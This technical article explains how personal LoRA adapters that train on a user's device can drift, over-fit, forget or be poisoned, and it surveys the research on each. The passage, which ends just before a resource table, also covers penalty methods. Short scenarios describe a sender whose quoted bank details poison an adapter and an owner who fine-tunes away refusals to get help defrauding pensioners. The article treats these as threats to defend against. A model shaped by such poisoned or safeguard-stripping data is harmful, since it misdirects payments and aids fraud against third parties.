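# Limiting drift, over-fitting and poisoning in personal models that learn on the device

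## What a personal adapter is and what can go wrong with it

A personal adapter is a small set of extra weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. A phone or laptop trains the adapter for one user and adds it to a language model already on the device. The weights of this base model stay frozen as its maker shipped them, and whatever the device learns about its owner goes into the adapter. The device trains the adapter on interaction data, which consists of the owner's writing, edits to drafts, ratings and replies, as well as content from other people that reaches the device.

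A model small enough for a phone is weaker than one in a data centre, but it serves a single person whose writing habits change slowly. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* that this regularity can make up for some of the lost size. Training on the device also keeps private text off the company's servers. However, the maker tested only the base model, and nobody has tested it with that person's adapter.

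### The update loop

Ana, a hypothetical user, manages rented flats and lets her laptop draft her e-mails. She asks for a note to a tenant about a boiler. The draft opens with a paragraph of pleasantries, which she deletes. She cuts the rest to two lines and sends them. A device that learns from this goes through five steps.

1. The interaction arrives. The device stores Ana's request, the draft, and the version she sent.
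2. A gate, meaning a rule that decides whether an interaction may train the adapter and with what weight, admits the record or rejects it. A gate might, for instance, drop text that Ana pasted from somewhere else.
3. The device computes a loss, a number that is high when the current model gives Ana's two lines a low probability.
4. The adapter changes. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every adapter weight, which direction of change would lower the loss (the gradient), and the device moves each weight a small step that way.
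5. Ana's next request runs through the base model plus the changed adapter, and her reaction to that draft becomes the next interaction.

A device can save up interactions and train overnight while it charges, or it can update during use on the inputs it is currently receiving, which researchers call test-time learning. Either way, each round of training influences the data used in the next. If the adapter has started to produce curt drafts and Ana, in a hurry, sends a few of them unedited, the device records this as approval of their curtness.

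The protections act at different stages of this loop. Gates filter examples before the loss is computed, and penalties for moving away from the base model are part of the loss. Update limits and restricted adapter families constrain how the weights can change. Monitoring checks the result, and rollback can undo it.

### What an update changes

A language model is mostly a stack of large tables of weights, called matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers *z*, by a matrix *W*. Nearly all the adapters at issue here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves *W* alone and adds a second path beside it:

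h = Wz + (α/r) · BAz

Here *h* is the layer's output, *A* and *B* are two thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling number. The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and the number of columns in *B*. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

Suppose *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or 4,194,304 weights. At rank 8, *A* and *B* each have 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 weights, so the device trains 32,768 weights, or 0.78 per cent of the matrix. Across a whole model the share can be even smaller, because designers often adapt only some of the matrices. Augenstein and colleagues put adapters on the attention matrices (the ones that relate words in a text to one another) of Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with about a billion weights. Their rank-4 adapter had 630,272 weights and their rank-32 adapter had about five million. At two bytes per weight, they take up about 1.3 and 10 megabytes.

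An adapter with 0.06 per cent of the weights can change more than 0.06 per cent of the behaviour, because the product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W* and can alter every entry in it. The rank limits the variety of patterns the alteration can follow, but one pattern may be enough to change the tone of every letter Ana sends.

Switching off LoRA's extra path restores the base model exactly, which helps a great deal with safety. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, use this to compare the adapted model with the original while holding only one copy of the large weights.

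### Measuring the change

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. If Ana's message has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its log-likelihood is ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.125 = −4.16. A log-likelihood closer to zero means that the model predicted the text better. The loss in step 3 is usually the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens, which is 4.16 / 3 = 1.39 here. This average is known as the cross-entropy.

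Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, which gives a number that is easier to picture. In the example, *e*^1.39 = 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.5, perplexity falls to 2.

Both numbers need a text to score. KL divergence needs only a prompt, because it compares the two models' probabilities directly:

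KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *y*, with *q* for the adapted model and *p* for the base model. For example, if the base model ends an e-mail with "Regards" or "Cheers" with probability 0.5 each, and the adapted model gives "Cheers" 0.9 and "Regards" 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping *q* and *p* in the example gives 0.51, so two papers' KL figures are comparable only if both calculated the divergence in the same direction.

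Paula and colleagues average this quantity over a reference set, a fixed set of prompts never used in training, measuring it only at the first token after each prompt. This takes little enough compute that a laptop can do it after every update. However, the score may not change when a reply begins normally but goes wrong in its second sentence.

### What the device imposes

A personal adapter has little data to learn from. Augenstein and colleagues gave each test user eight examples, enough for two training steps of four examples each, and defend that number as typical of mobile applications. On a task of writing Amazon reviews in the user's manner, Gemma 3 1B with no adapter had a perplexity of about 35 (a cross-entropy of 3.566). One adapter shared by all users lowered perplexity to 17.9. Training a separate adapter for each user, starting from the shared one, lowered it to 17.8. Almost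 all of the gain came from learning what reviews look like rather than from learning about the person.

In the same experiment, cross-entropy improved for every user, but ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the generated review shares with the user's real one, improved for only 60 per cent of them. A device that tracks only its own loss will therefore record an improvement in many cases where the text has got no better. The experiment ran on server accelerators and used public reviews in place of private data.

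One way around the shortage of data is to generate more. Zhong, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider a single user's history too small for effective fine-tuning, so their system in *Towards On-Device Personalization* uploads it to a large cloud model, which writes similar examples for the device to train on. This may well work, but it gives up much of the privacy that justified training on the device.

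Having so little data is a bigger problem when it all comes from one user. A company that trains on text from a million people can expect oddities to average out. Ana's adapter trains only on her week of text, so if that week is unusual, there is no other data to offset it.

The sources disagree about the memory constraint. According to Augenstein and colleagues, high-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes of working memory, shared by the operating system, applications, graphics and model, and the weights of one representative phone model fill 3.2 gigabytes even after quantisation to 4 bits per weight. Makers size such models so that phones have just enough memory to produce answers. Training needs more because backpropagation also uses the intermediate results of every layer. Augenstein and colleagues conclude that gradient training of adapters is generally infeasible on phones for the best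 on-device models. They propose using a second network that writes the adapter without gradient training.

"Infeasible" looks too strong. Eleven months earlier, *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, by Song and Tang (2025) of Apple, had reported training LoRA adapters on an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their program splits the model into blocks, keeps intermediate results in files that it maps into memory on demand, and unpacks each block's base weights only when the computation reaches that block. Peak memory ranged from 320 megabytes for a model with half a billion weights to about one gigabyte for one with four billion. One training step on a 256-token text took between 4 and 29 seconds. Gemma 3 1B took 9.5 seconds, so a pass over eight short messages would take little more than a minute.

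The Apple result also has limits. Song and Tang tested only one phone model, and training slowed as the text got longer. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, a step took 9 seconds on 256 tokens and 34 seconds on 1,024. Operating systems also cap the memory of background tasks and may interrupt them. Time and memory were measured on the phone, but the learning curves came from a server. It seems fair to conclude that a recent phone can train a small adapter on short messages, but that nobody has shown one doing so every night for a year.

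That gap exists across the field. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 methods meant for fine-tuning on devices. Seven had run only in simulation, and four only on developer boards or PCs. The other two had run on phones, but one of these sent the user's data to a server to prepare the training. Geng and colleagues wrote their own framework in C++ and used it to train several small models on real phones, so the obstacle is partly missing software.

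The last constraint is that no staff see the data. In a data centre, engineers can read samples of the training text, notice a problem and stop the run. On a private device, the promise of privacy prevents this unless the owner agrees to it. For example, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* describes the collection and review of additional recordings and text from users who opt in. Without that consent, an automatic check on the device has to detect problems instead.

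### What shipped assistants do now

Apple's and OpenAI's assistants both personalise, and neither company describes training separate weights for each user.

Apple comes closest to Ana's case. The Siri that Apple (2026) announced in June drafts messages in the punctuation and tone the user normally uses with each recipient, such as short bullet points for a manager who usually gets them. Apple does not explain how Siri learns the tone. Its privacy notice of September 2026 suggests retrieval, since it describes a system that finds the relevant data on the device and provides it to the model. In a June account of its foundation models, Apple also says that it does not train them on private data or user interactions. That promise covers the shared models and would still allow a private adapter, but Apple does not mention one.

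ChatGPT relies on notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system began saving facts at users' request in April 2024, a background process began drawing on past chats as well in April 2025, and the 2026 version builds its whole memory on that process. Users can read and correct a summary of this memory. OpenAI may also train on chats and saved memories if a user leaves a certain setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*, but this training improves models that everyone shares.

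These two companies' products are not the whole market, but they suggest why a cautious company might prefer notes. Ana can find and delete a false statement about herself in a memory summary, but she can't find the weights in an adapter that make her sound brusque. However, the model must reread the notes with every request, which slows each answer and takes up room in the prompt. Augenstein and colleagues give these drawbacks as a reason to put lasting traits into weights instead.

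### Five things that can happen to Ana's assistant

An adapter over-fits when it matches its few training examples so closely that its answers to new requests get worse. For example, after Ana spends a week writing to tenants about a broken lift, the adapter puts an apology for the lift into a draft for her accountant. The sign of over-fitting is that loss keeps falling on the training messages but rises on messages of hers that the device held back from training.

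Drift is the cumulative movement of behaviour away from the base model over many updates. Each of Ana's edits is small, such as a shortened sentence or a dropped greeting, but after eight months the assistant answers a question about medicine doses in four words and leaves out the warning, even though she never gave it feedback about medicine. Drift appears as a gradual rise in KL divergence from the base model on a reference set.

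Forgetting occurs when later updates destroy something that the model or the adapter could do before. Ana used to write to her brother in Slovene, and the adapter had learned his nickname and her jokes. After a long run of English business mail, it has lost both. To measure forgetting, Paula and colleagues test every earlier task again after each new round of training and subtract the old score from the new one. If accuracy on a task was 80 per cent just after the device learned it and is 65 per cent at the end, the difference is −15 points. The amount of drift does not reliably show how much a model has forgotten. A model may drift far without losing any ability, or it may forget how Ana writes in Slovene while showing almost no drift on a reference set that contains no Slovene.

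The user's preferences can also change. Suppose Ana takes a job at a law firm and wants long, formal letters. The adapter should follow this change, so holding it near its old behaviour is now a mistake. Preference change looks much like the other cases because the loss on old messages rises, the KL divergence may rise too, and earlier habits disappear.

Poisoning means that someone chooses or alters the training data to make the model behave as they want. For example, a contractor writes to Ana every few days, always including the same bank details and a line about paying promptly. She quotes these messages in her replies, and the quoted text passes through the gate into the training data. Eventually, when she drafts a payment instruction for somebody else, the assistant fills in the contractor's account number. Its responses to ordinary prompts may not have changed at all.

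So no single measurement separates the five. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the base model, but not whether Ana wanted the change. A tight limit on that distance restrains drift, but it also restrains the model's adaptation to her new job, and a poisoned response to one rare kind of request may still fall within the limit. To tell the cases apart, a device needs some information about where the data came from.

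### Who supplies the data

Four kinds of people can put text into the loop, and the harm lands in different places.

- Ana herself supplies most of it, with no hostile intent. Her accidents cost her good drafts. They can also cost the people she writes about, if the adapter memorises a line about one tenant's debts and reproduces it in a letter to another.
- Someone who borrows the laptop, such as a child, a colleague or a jealous partner, types under her name. The harm falls on Ana, and on anyone who receives a message that she did not check. Where eight examples can make up a training set, an hour at the keyboard is a large share of the evidence about her.
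- Senders of messages and authors of web pages never touch the device. As Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out, text from an e-mail, a web page or a shared document can reach an assistant in the same stream as the owner's instructions. For an assistant that only reads, the danger lasts as long as the text is in front of it. Once the text has trained an adapter, deleting the e-mail no longer helps. Ana is a victim here, and so is a tenant who pays rent into the wrong account.
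- An owner may want the safeguards gone. He feeds the adapter examples in which the assistant complies with requests that the base model refuses, say for help with defrauding pensioners. He is content with the result, and the harm falls on the pensioners. Ana would welcome a check that caught the contractor's bank details, whereas this owner has every reason to disable the check, and he holds the device it runs on.

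## How ordinary use makes an adapter worse

An adapter can get worse just because Ana keeps writing letters and the device keeps training on them, even without a hostile sender or an owner trying to remove the safeguards.

### Memorising a handful of messages

Suppose the device trains on thirty of Ana's e-mails. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the words she wrote. The model can achieve this by learning what the e-mails have in common, such as short sentences and no greeting, which also helps it predict her next e-mail. But it can also lower the loss by learning that one e-mail mentions a lift engineer called Novak, which helps with almost nothing else.

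On the first pass over the data, all thirty messages push the weights towards the habits they share, so the adapter tends to learn those first. After a few passes it predicts them well. Most of the remaining loss then comes from details like the engineer's name, so further training goes into memorising those. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so memorising a detail also lowers the probability of other wordings that would have suited Ana just as well.

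In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a server to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 300 worked answers to science questions. Two passes lowered perplexity on unseen answers slightly, from 4.80 to 4.51, but it rose to 14.77 after six passes and 40.53 after ten. The share of questions with a correct final answer changed little, from 22 per cent after the second pass to 25 per cent at the end, so a check on correct answers alone would have missed the rise in perplexity.

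The damage did show up on less familiar material. Ruan and colleagues compared a mathematics adapter after three and ten training passes. Both versions solved about 76 per cent of problems like those in training. On six other sets of problems, the ten-pass version did 2.1 points worse on average than the three-pass version. It also did 1.7 points worse when a harmless opening phrase followed the question. These losses are small, but the wording of a mathematical solution matters little if the answer is right, and Ana mainly wants her adapter for its wording. The jump in perplexity is therefore probably more relevant to her.

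Lowering the learning rate, which scales each training step, only delays the problem. At a tenth of the original rate, perplexity stayed fairly low for ten passes but reached 16 by the twentieth.

Studies disagree somewhat about how readily LoRA memorises. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that it memorises much less than training all of a model's weights, and that duplicated examples do not have their usual strong effect. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) suggests when this protection fails. Joining many training examples into long sequences left LoRA with too little memorisation to study, but training for 20 passes on separate examples of at most 25 tokens produced plenty. A phone that trains repeatedly on a few short messages is closer to the second set-up.

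### Errors that carry over

A single over-fitted adapter does limited harm if the device throws it away. The trouble grows when the next update starts from it. A simple way to picture this is to split each update into a useful part *g*, which reflects Ana's habits, and an accidental part *e*, which reflects whatever was odd about that day's messages:

adapter after T updates = (g₁ + … + g_T) + (e₁ + … + e_T)

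Once the adapter has learned the user's habits, the useful part of each update shrinks towards zero, but each update still adds an accidental change of typical size *s*. After *T* updates, the sum of these changes has a typical size of *s*√*T* if their directions are unrelated, or *sT* if they all point in the same direction. After 16 updates, the total is 4*s* or 16*s*, compared with *s* for an adapter trained once from scratch.

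This picture leaves out correction. The loss rises when the adapter predicts something Ana did not write, so a later message can undo an earlier error, but only if the later data include a situation in which the error appears. If the adapter has learned to apologise for the lift in letters to accountants, and Ana writes to her accountant twice a year, the error may persist for a long time.

### Training on the assistant's own drafts

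Accidents in the training data are most likely to push an adapter in one direction when the adapter has helped shape that data. Suppose Ana wants half of her replies curt and half of them full, and the adapter gives a curt reply a probability of 60 per cent. If the device always drafts the likelier version, every draft is curt. Out of a hundred drafts, fifty suit her. She rewrites ten of the other fifty and sends the rest unchanged because she is busy. She has now sent 90 curt replies and 10 full ones, and an adapter that learns these proportions raises the probability of a curt reply from 60 per cent to 90.

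The device's own measurements would look excellent at this point, because a model easily predicts text it wrote itself. Choosing drafts at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would be safer. With the same rate of corrections, the curt share would fall, but slowly, from 60 per cent to 58.

Model-written text can be useful training data when it comes from a better model. In the cloud-assisted system of Zhong and colleagues, a model with three billion weights wrote extra examples for one with half a billion. The smaller model's accuracy at predicting a user's movie tags was 24 per cent with the user's own data alone, 36 per cent with all the generated examples added, and 39 per cent after filters removed the poor ones. Ana's drafts, by contrast, come from the same model that trains on them, so they can be useful training data only where she changed them or read them properly before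 sending.

### Four updates on real writing

The best evidence on how an adapter changes over time comes from *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which proposes a remedy that trains only on selected interactions and looks up old texts while writing. To test it, Kim and Kim also ran simpler adapters over the same histories, and one of them got steadily worse.

Kim and Kim took 100 users for each of two writing tasks. In the first, the model writes the abstract of a scientific paper from its title. In the second, it writes a product review from the product's description, the star rating and a one-line summary. They sorted each person's texts by date and divided them into five periods. Within each period, the first 90 per cent of the texts were available for training and the last 10 per cent were used for testing. The base model was Gemma 3 4B, which has four billion weights, and the adapters were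 LoRA of rank 8, trained for two passes per period.

A test of this kind needs people whose writing changes. Kim and Kim compared each person's texts from the first and last periods, then compared that difference with the difference between random portions of the same person's texts. For abstracts, the difference in meaning was 7.1 times as large as between random portions, and the difference in the use of function words such as "the" and "of", a common marker of style, was 2.8 times as large. For reviews, the two figures were 4.1 and 4.3, and the mix of star ratings had also shifted. Kim and Kim acknowledge that not every change in writing is a change in preference. A chemist who moves to a new subject, for example, may want the same sort of prose as before.

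The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual versions balance the share of the draft that appears in the real text against the share of the real text that appears in the draft.

ROUGE is a crude measure. If Ana wrote "Plumber comes Tuesday at nine" and the model drafts "Plumber comes Thursday at nine", both scores are 0.8, although the tenant would stay in on the wrong day. "Your boiler repair is booked for Tuesday morning" is a good message but scores 0.15. In the abstract task, the model is given only a title, so it has to invent the findings, and learning the user's style won't help it get them right. Differences between averages over many users are still informative, but a score is weak evidence of whether a single draft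 was good.

The table gives ROUGE-1 in each period after the first. "Latest period" is a new adapter trained on that period's texts alone. "Cumulative" is an adapter trained on everything so far.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts: base model | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| Abstracts: latest period | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| Abstracts: cumulative | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
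| Reviews: base model | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Reviews: latest period | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| Reviews: cumulative | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.306 |

On abstracts, the cumulative adapter starts out as good as the latest-period adapter but loses about 12 per cent of its score over four periods. From the third period on, users would have been better off with no adapter. Harder test texts can't explain the fall, because the base model's score barely changes. Luck in training is also an unlikely explanation. When Kim and Kim retrained the latest-period adapter for 20 users with three random seeds, its score varied by about 0.005, whereas the cumulative adapter's score fell by 0.037. However, they did not repeat the cumulative run.

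The mechanism behind the damage is less clear. On both tasks, the cumulative adapter's average scores match to three decimal places those of an adapter that Kim and Kim updated in every period on all of that period's texts. They therefore seem to have carried the cumulative adapter forward rather than retraining it from scratch, and carrying it forward would let errors build up. The amount of training also seems to matter. Updating on a random 30 per cent of the texts gave an average of 0.312, compared with 0.300 for all of them, even though a random sample should contain the same proportion of odd or outdated material. The latest-period adapter also has an advantage unrelated to noise, because it trains on the texts written just before the test. Two methods designed to protect earlier learning, EWC-LoRA and O-LoRA, also got worse on abstracts.

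On reviews, the cumulative adapter declined less, from 0.310 to 0.306, and stayed above the base model. On ROUGE-L, though, it was slightly below the base model in every period, at 0.122 or 0.123 against 0.125, so its small advantage depends on the choice of score. Kim and Kim don't explain why reviews held up better. The reviewers had about half as many texts as the researchers, which means fewer training steps, and their subject matter changed less. The review prompt also gives the model far more information. Any of these could be the reason.

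### Noisier text, a swapped user and memorised wording

In their appendices, Kim and Kim test whether their method breaks under rougher conditions. They leave the cumulative adapter out of these tests, so the results don't show how much worse it might have got.

A test on noisier data used the raw Amazon reviews from which the benchmark comes, with 20 users in each of three categories (books, CDs and films). The noise in these reviews was natural, not injected. Adapters trained on the latest period still beat the base model in all three categories, by 0.004 to 0.011. CAMA, a method that keeps updating one adapter on a mix of older texts and texts the model already predicts confidently, fell below the base model in all three, although it had been ahead on the tidier reviews. The sample is only 20 people per category, but the result fits the idea that messy data harms a long-lived adapter more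 than one the device regularly replaces.

Kim and Kim tested sudden change on 20 users in the abstract task. They kept each user's first two periods, replaced the next two with a different researcher's work, and then switched back. The full SPRInG system lost at most 0.007 ROUGE-1 compared with an undisturbed run, and it was within 0.003 after the switch back. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may equally mean that the score depends little on who the person is. The adapter has perhaps learned how abstracts sound more than how one researcher writes. Augenstein and colleagues' finding that a shared adapter brought nearly all of the gain is consistent with this. SPRInG also looks up old texts when it writes, which accounts for much of its lead, so the test is weak evidence about how an adapter would behave alone.

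Kim and Kim looked for memorisation by splitting the texts into a part used for training and a part never used, then comparing scores on the two. With the adapter alone, ROUGE-1 was 0.261 on both. With old texts added to the prompt, it was 0.354 on the training part and 0.351 on the unused part. These scores show no sign of widespread memorising, as one would expect after two passes over a selected third of the data. But 0.261 is well below the 0.324 that the adapter alone scored in the main experiment, so this adapter may have memorised little because it learned little. An average over whole abstracts would also miss a single memorised account number.

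### Longer streams

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) followed 200 test users per task over more updates. It split each person's reviews or abstracts into chunks of at most eight texts, updated the adapter after each chunk, and tested it on the next one, for up to 16 chunks. The base model, Qwen2.5 7B, had already trained on other people's texts of the same kind. This makes it a stronger baseline than the one in SPRInG, because an adapter can't beat it just by learning what an abstract looks like.

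In one of their comparisons, they retrained a LoRA adapter from scratch on the whole history at every update. The adapter raised average ROUGE-1 on reviews from the base model's 0.279 to 0.326, but lowered it on abstracts from 0.399 to 0.392. Retraining from scratch rules out errors inherited from earlier adapters as the cause, but it does not guarantee an improvement over the base model. The pattern matches SPRInG's, although both abstract tasks come from the same benchmark, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

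WASP uses a second network to generate the adapter instead of training on the user's data. This network, trained beforehand on tens of thousands of other users, processes each new chunk of text, revises a compact record of the user, and generates the adapter from that record. Each revision starts from a learned mixture of the old record and a fixed starting point, which always pulls the record partly back toward that point. Xie and colleagues report that quality stayed stable as histories grew, averaging 0.336 on reviews and 0.405 on abstracts. A version that stopped after the first chunk of eight texts scored 0.329 and 0.401, so everything the user wrote after that added less than 0.01 to either score.

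Average scores of this kind don't show whether an adapter follows a real change of mind. Xie and colleagues tested this with invented users who like or dislike four film genres. A first chunk of ratings sets the preferences, and a second reverses some, confirms others and leaves the rest out. The LoRA adapter retrained on both chunks gave the right answer for reversed genres 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, because the history holds two ratings for and two against each reversed genre, and ordinary training gives old and new ratings the same weight. WASP was right every time, but it had been trained on 96,000 episodes built to the same plan, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The failure of plain retraining is the more useful finding because it applies to Ana, who moves to the law firm with two years of curt e-mails in her history.

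### The price in general ability

SPRInG and WASP score an adapter on the user's own kind of text. An older benchmark, *Profit* (Collins, Wu and colleagues, 2023), also measured the performance lost on other text. It used PaLM 8B, a Google model, and trained a soft prompt instead of LoRA. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors placed before the user's text, here ten vectors with 40,960 numbers in total. Many simulated users first trained a shared prompt together. Each of 32 new users then adapted it to 256 examples of their own, and Collins and colleagues tested the result on that user's tasks and on everybody's.

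With a high learning rate, the score on the user's own tasks reached 0.32 ROUGE-L within ten passes, but the score on everybody's tasks dropped to 0.15. With a rate about thirty times lower, the user's score also reached 0.32 and the general score stayed at 0.19 or above, but this took 64 passes. Keeping training short to save a phone's battery therefore favors the more damaging setting. Collins and colleagues found that penalizing the size of the weights, or averaging the new prompt with the old, improved the trade-off without the long training.

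The result for sixty-four gentle passes doesn't necessarily contradict Ruan and colleagues' finding that long training does harm even at a low rate, because the two papers measured different things. One measured performance on other people's tasks and the other measured the perplexity of unseen answers, and a low rate may protect the first for longer than the second. The simulated users in the 2023 benchmark were also slices of a task collection, so one "user" might consist entirely of irony detection and bear little resemblance to a person with a style.

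### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these adapters was trained on a phone. Xie and colleagues describe WASP as suitable for devices, but they trained it on 32 data-centre processors and did not run it on a device. Zhong and colleagues trained their model on a workstation, then timed it on Android. It is still an open question whether interrupted updates or a quantised base model make an adapter degrade faster.

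The people studied are also unusual. To get long histories, Kim and Kim chose researchers with more than 500 publications and reviewers with more than 300 reviews. The researchers' co-authors presumably wrote many of the abstracts, so the "personal" style in that task may be a laboratory's. The experiment by Augenstein and colleagues is at the other extreme, with eight examples per user. Ana's first few months of data fall between the two, and would include pasted quotations, half-finished notes and messages she regretted.

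More importantly, the texts in SPRInG and WASP were written before any assistant existed. The reviewers never saw a draft, so they never accepted a bad one out of haste, and the feedback loop that turned 60 per cent into 90 could not start. Some of these histories may cover years, but SPRInG's adapters were updated only four times after the initial training and WASP's at most sixteen times. A laptop that trains every night updates its adapter 365 times a year.

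## Penalties that pull the adapter toward the base model

Ordinary training moves an adapter wherever the latest messages push it. A penalty adds a pull the other way. The device computes the usual loss on Ana's messages and adds a second term that grows as the adapter moves away from a chosen point, the anchor:

total loss = loss on the messages + penalty for distance from the anchor

Training minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the adapter stops changing when a further step would increase the penalty more than it reduces the loss. The penalty can pull the adapter toward the base model or toward an earlier version of the adapter, and this choice makes a large difference over many updates.

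### Squared distance between weights

The simplest penalty squares the change in each weight and adds up the squares. Researchers call it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

penalty = (L/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the anchor, and L is the strength of the penalty, which the maker has to choose.

With LoRA, the base model is the point where the product *BA* is zero. The penalty becomes (L/2) · ‖(α/r)BA‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The device doesn't need a saved copy of the anchor. It also doesn't need to form the large product *BA*, because it can compute the same sum from *BᵀB* and *AAᵀ*, which are only 8 by 8 at rank 8.

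Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every trained weight a little at each step, has a similar effect on LoRA. Kim and Kim used it, but their settings shrank the weights by at most one part in a million per step, which is far too little to hold an adapter near the base model.

A single weight is enough to see what a stronger penalty does. Suppose the base model has the weight at 0, and Ana's messages would prefer it at *d*. The loss on her messages is (h/2)(x − d)², where the curvature *h* is a measure of how quickly the loss rises as the weight *x* moves away from *d*. The penalty is (L/2)x². The total is lowest where the two slopes cancel, h(x − d) + Lx = 0, which gives

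x = h/(h + L) · d

With h = 1 and L = 3, the weight goes 25 per cent of the way to the value that the data prefer.

A real adapter can move in many directions, each with its own curvature *h*. If nearly all of Ana's messages support a change, such as dropping the greeting, *h* might be 9, and the adapter goes 75 per cent of the way. A change that only one message supports, such as the name of the lift engineer, might have an *h* of one third, and the adapter goes 10 per cent of the way. This is why the penalty helps against over-fitting. But the habits in Ana's few Slovene messages to her brother also have low curvature, so the penalty limits how much the adapter learns of them too.

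### Weighting each change by its effect

Some weights matter much more to the output than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, therefore multiplies each squared change by a measure of importance. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty as

penalty = (L/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. To estimate Fᵢ, the device runs the model on old data, takes the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to that weight, squares it and averages the results. The adapter can then freely change weights that had little effect on the model's output for the old data.

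These Fᵢ are the diagonal of a larger matrix that also records how pairs of weights act together. For an adapter with 630,272 weights, the full matrix would have about 400 billion entries, so a device could keep only the diagonal.

EWC usually protects earlier learning, so its anchor is an earlier trained state, not necessarily the base model. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a version in which every earlier task has its own anchor and Fisher matrix. If the matrices are diagonal, memory need not grow with the number of tasks, because the squared distances add up to a single squared distance from a weighted average of the anchors, plus a constant.

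*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the method to LoRA on an image model. The adapted method needs extra memory only for one accumulated Fisher matrix. However, it merges each finished adapter into the base weights. A personal device should not do this, because switching off the adapter would no longer restore the model as shipped.

### Distance between outputs

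A KL penalty measures the change in what the model would write instead of the change in its weights:

penalty = β · average over prompts of KL(adapted ‖ base)

The device runs each prompt once with the adapter and once without it, then compares the probabilities using KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two models. KL(adapted ‖ base) is large when the adapted model gives a high probability to text that was unlikely under the base model. KL(base ‖ adapted) is large when the adapted model gives almost no probability to text that the base model often produced.

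With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for one position in a text take up half a megabyte, and those for a 256-token message take up 128 megabytes. That is 40% of the 320 megabytes in which Song and Tang trained their smallest model. To save memory, a device could keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or compare only a few positions, but it would then miss changes in the other tokens or positions. If the prompts are fixed, it can compute the base model's probabilities once and store them. These prompts must not come from the reference set, which has to stay out of training.

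EWC and the KL penalty are closely related, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain. The divergence can't go below the zero that it has for identical models, so its slope at that point is also zero. For a small change in the weights, the main remaining term is therefore quadratic, and with only the diagonal kept it is

KL ≈ ½ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

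This is the EWC penalty if the Fᵢ are averages over the old model's own outputs. EWC can therefore approximate a KL penalty on old data that the device no longer has, but the approximation gets worse as the adapter moves further from the old model.

### Keeping updates at right angles

O-LoRA, short for orthogonal LoRA, gives each round of training a new adapter and discourages it from using the same directions as the earlier ones. In the notation used here, one way to write the penalty is

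penalty = L · Σ ‖Aᵢ Aₜᵀ‖²

where *Aₜ* belongs to the new adapter and the sum runs over all earlier ones. The rows of *A* determine which patterns in a layer's input the adapter responds to. If the penalty is zero, an input made up entirely of the old patterns gets no response from the new adapter, so in that layer the new training can't disturb what the model does with it.

Keeping each new adapter at right angles to the earlier ones protects earlier updates from later ones, including earlier updates that were mistakes. It does not limit the distance from the base model. The free directions also run out, because a matrix with 2,048 columns has room for only 256 rank-8 adapters at right angles to one another. A laptop that trains a new adapter every night would use them up in under nine months.

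### Turning the adapter down afterwards

A device can also train without any penalty and then multiply the adapter's contribution by a factor *s* between 0 and 1:

h = Wz + s · (α/r) · BAz

Setting s = 0 gives the base model, and s = 1 applies the full adapter. (Here *h* is the layer's output, as before, not the curvature.) Collins and colleagues used a similar idea when they averaged a new soft prompt with the old one. The advantage of scaling is that the device can try several values of s on messages it held back from training, without retraining.

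For a single weight, scaling by s = 0.25 gives the same result as the penalty with h = 1 and L = 3. With many weights, the two differ. The penalty left 75 per cent of the well-supported change and 10 per cent of the accidental one, whereas scaling leaves 25 per cent of both.

The table compares resource requirements for Augenstein and colleagues' rank-4 adapter, which has 630,272 weights, assuming two bytes per number. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and none of the experiments described below ran on a phone.

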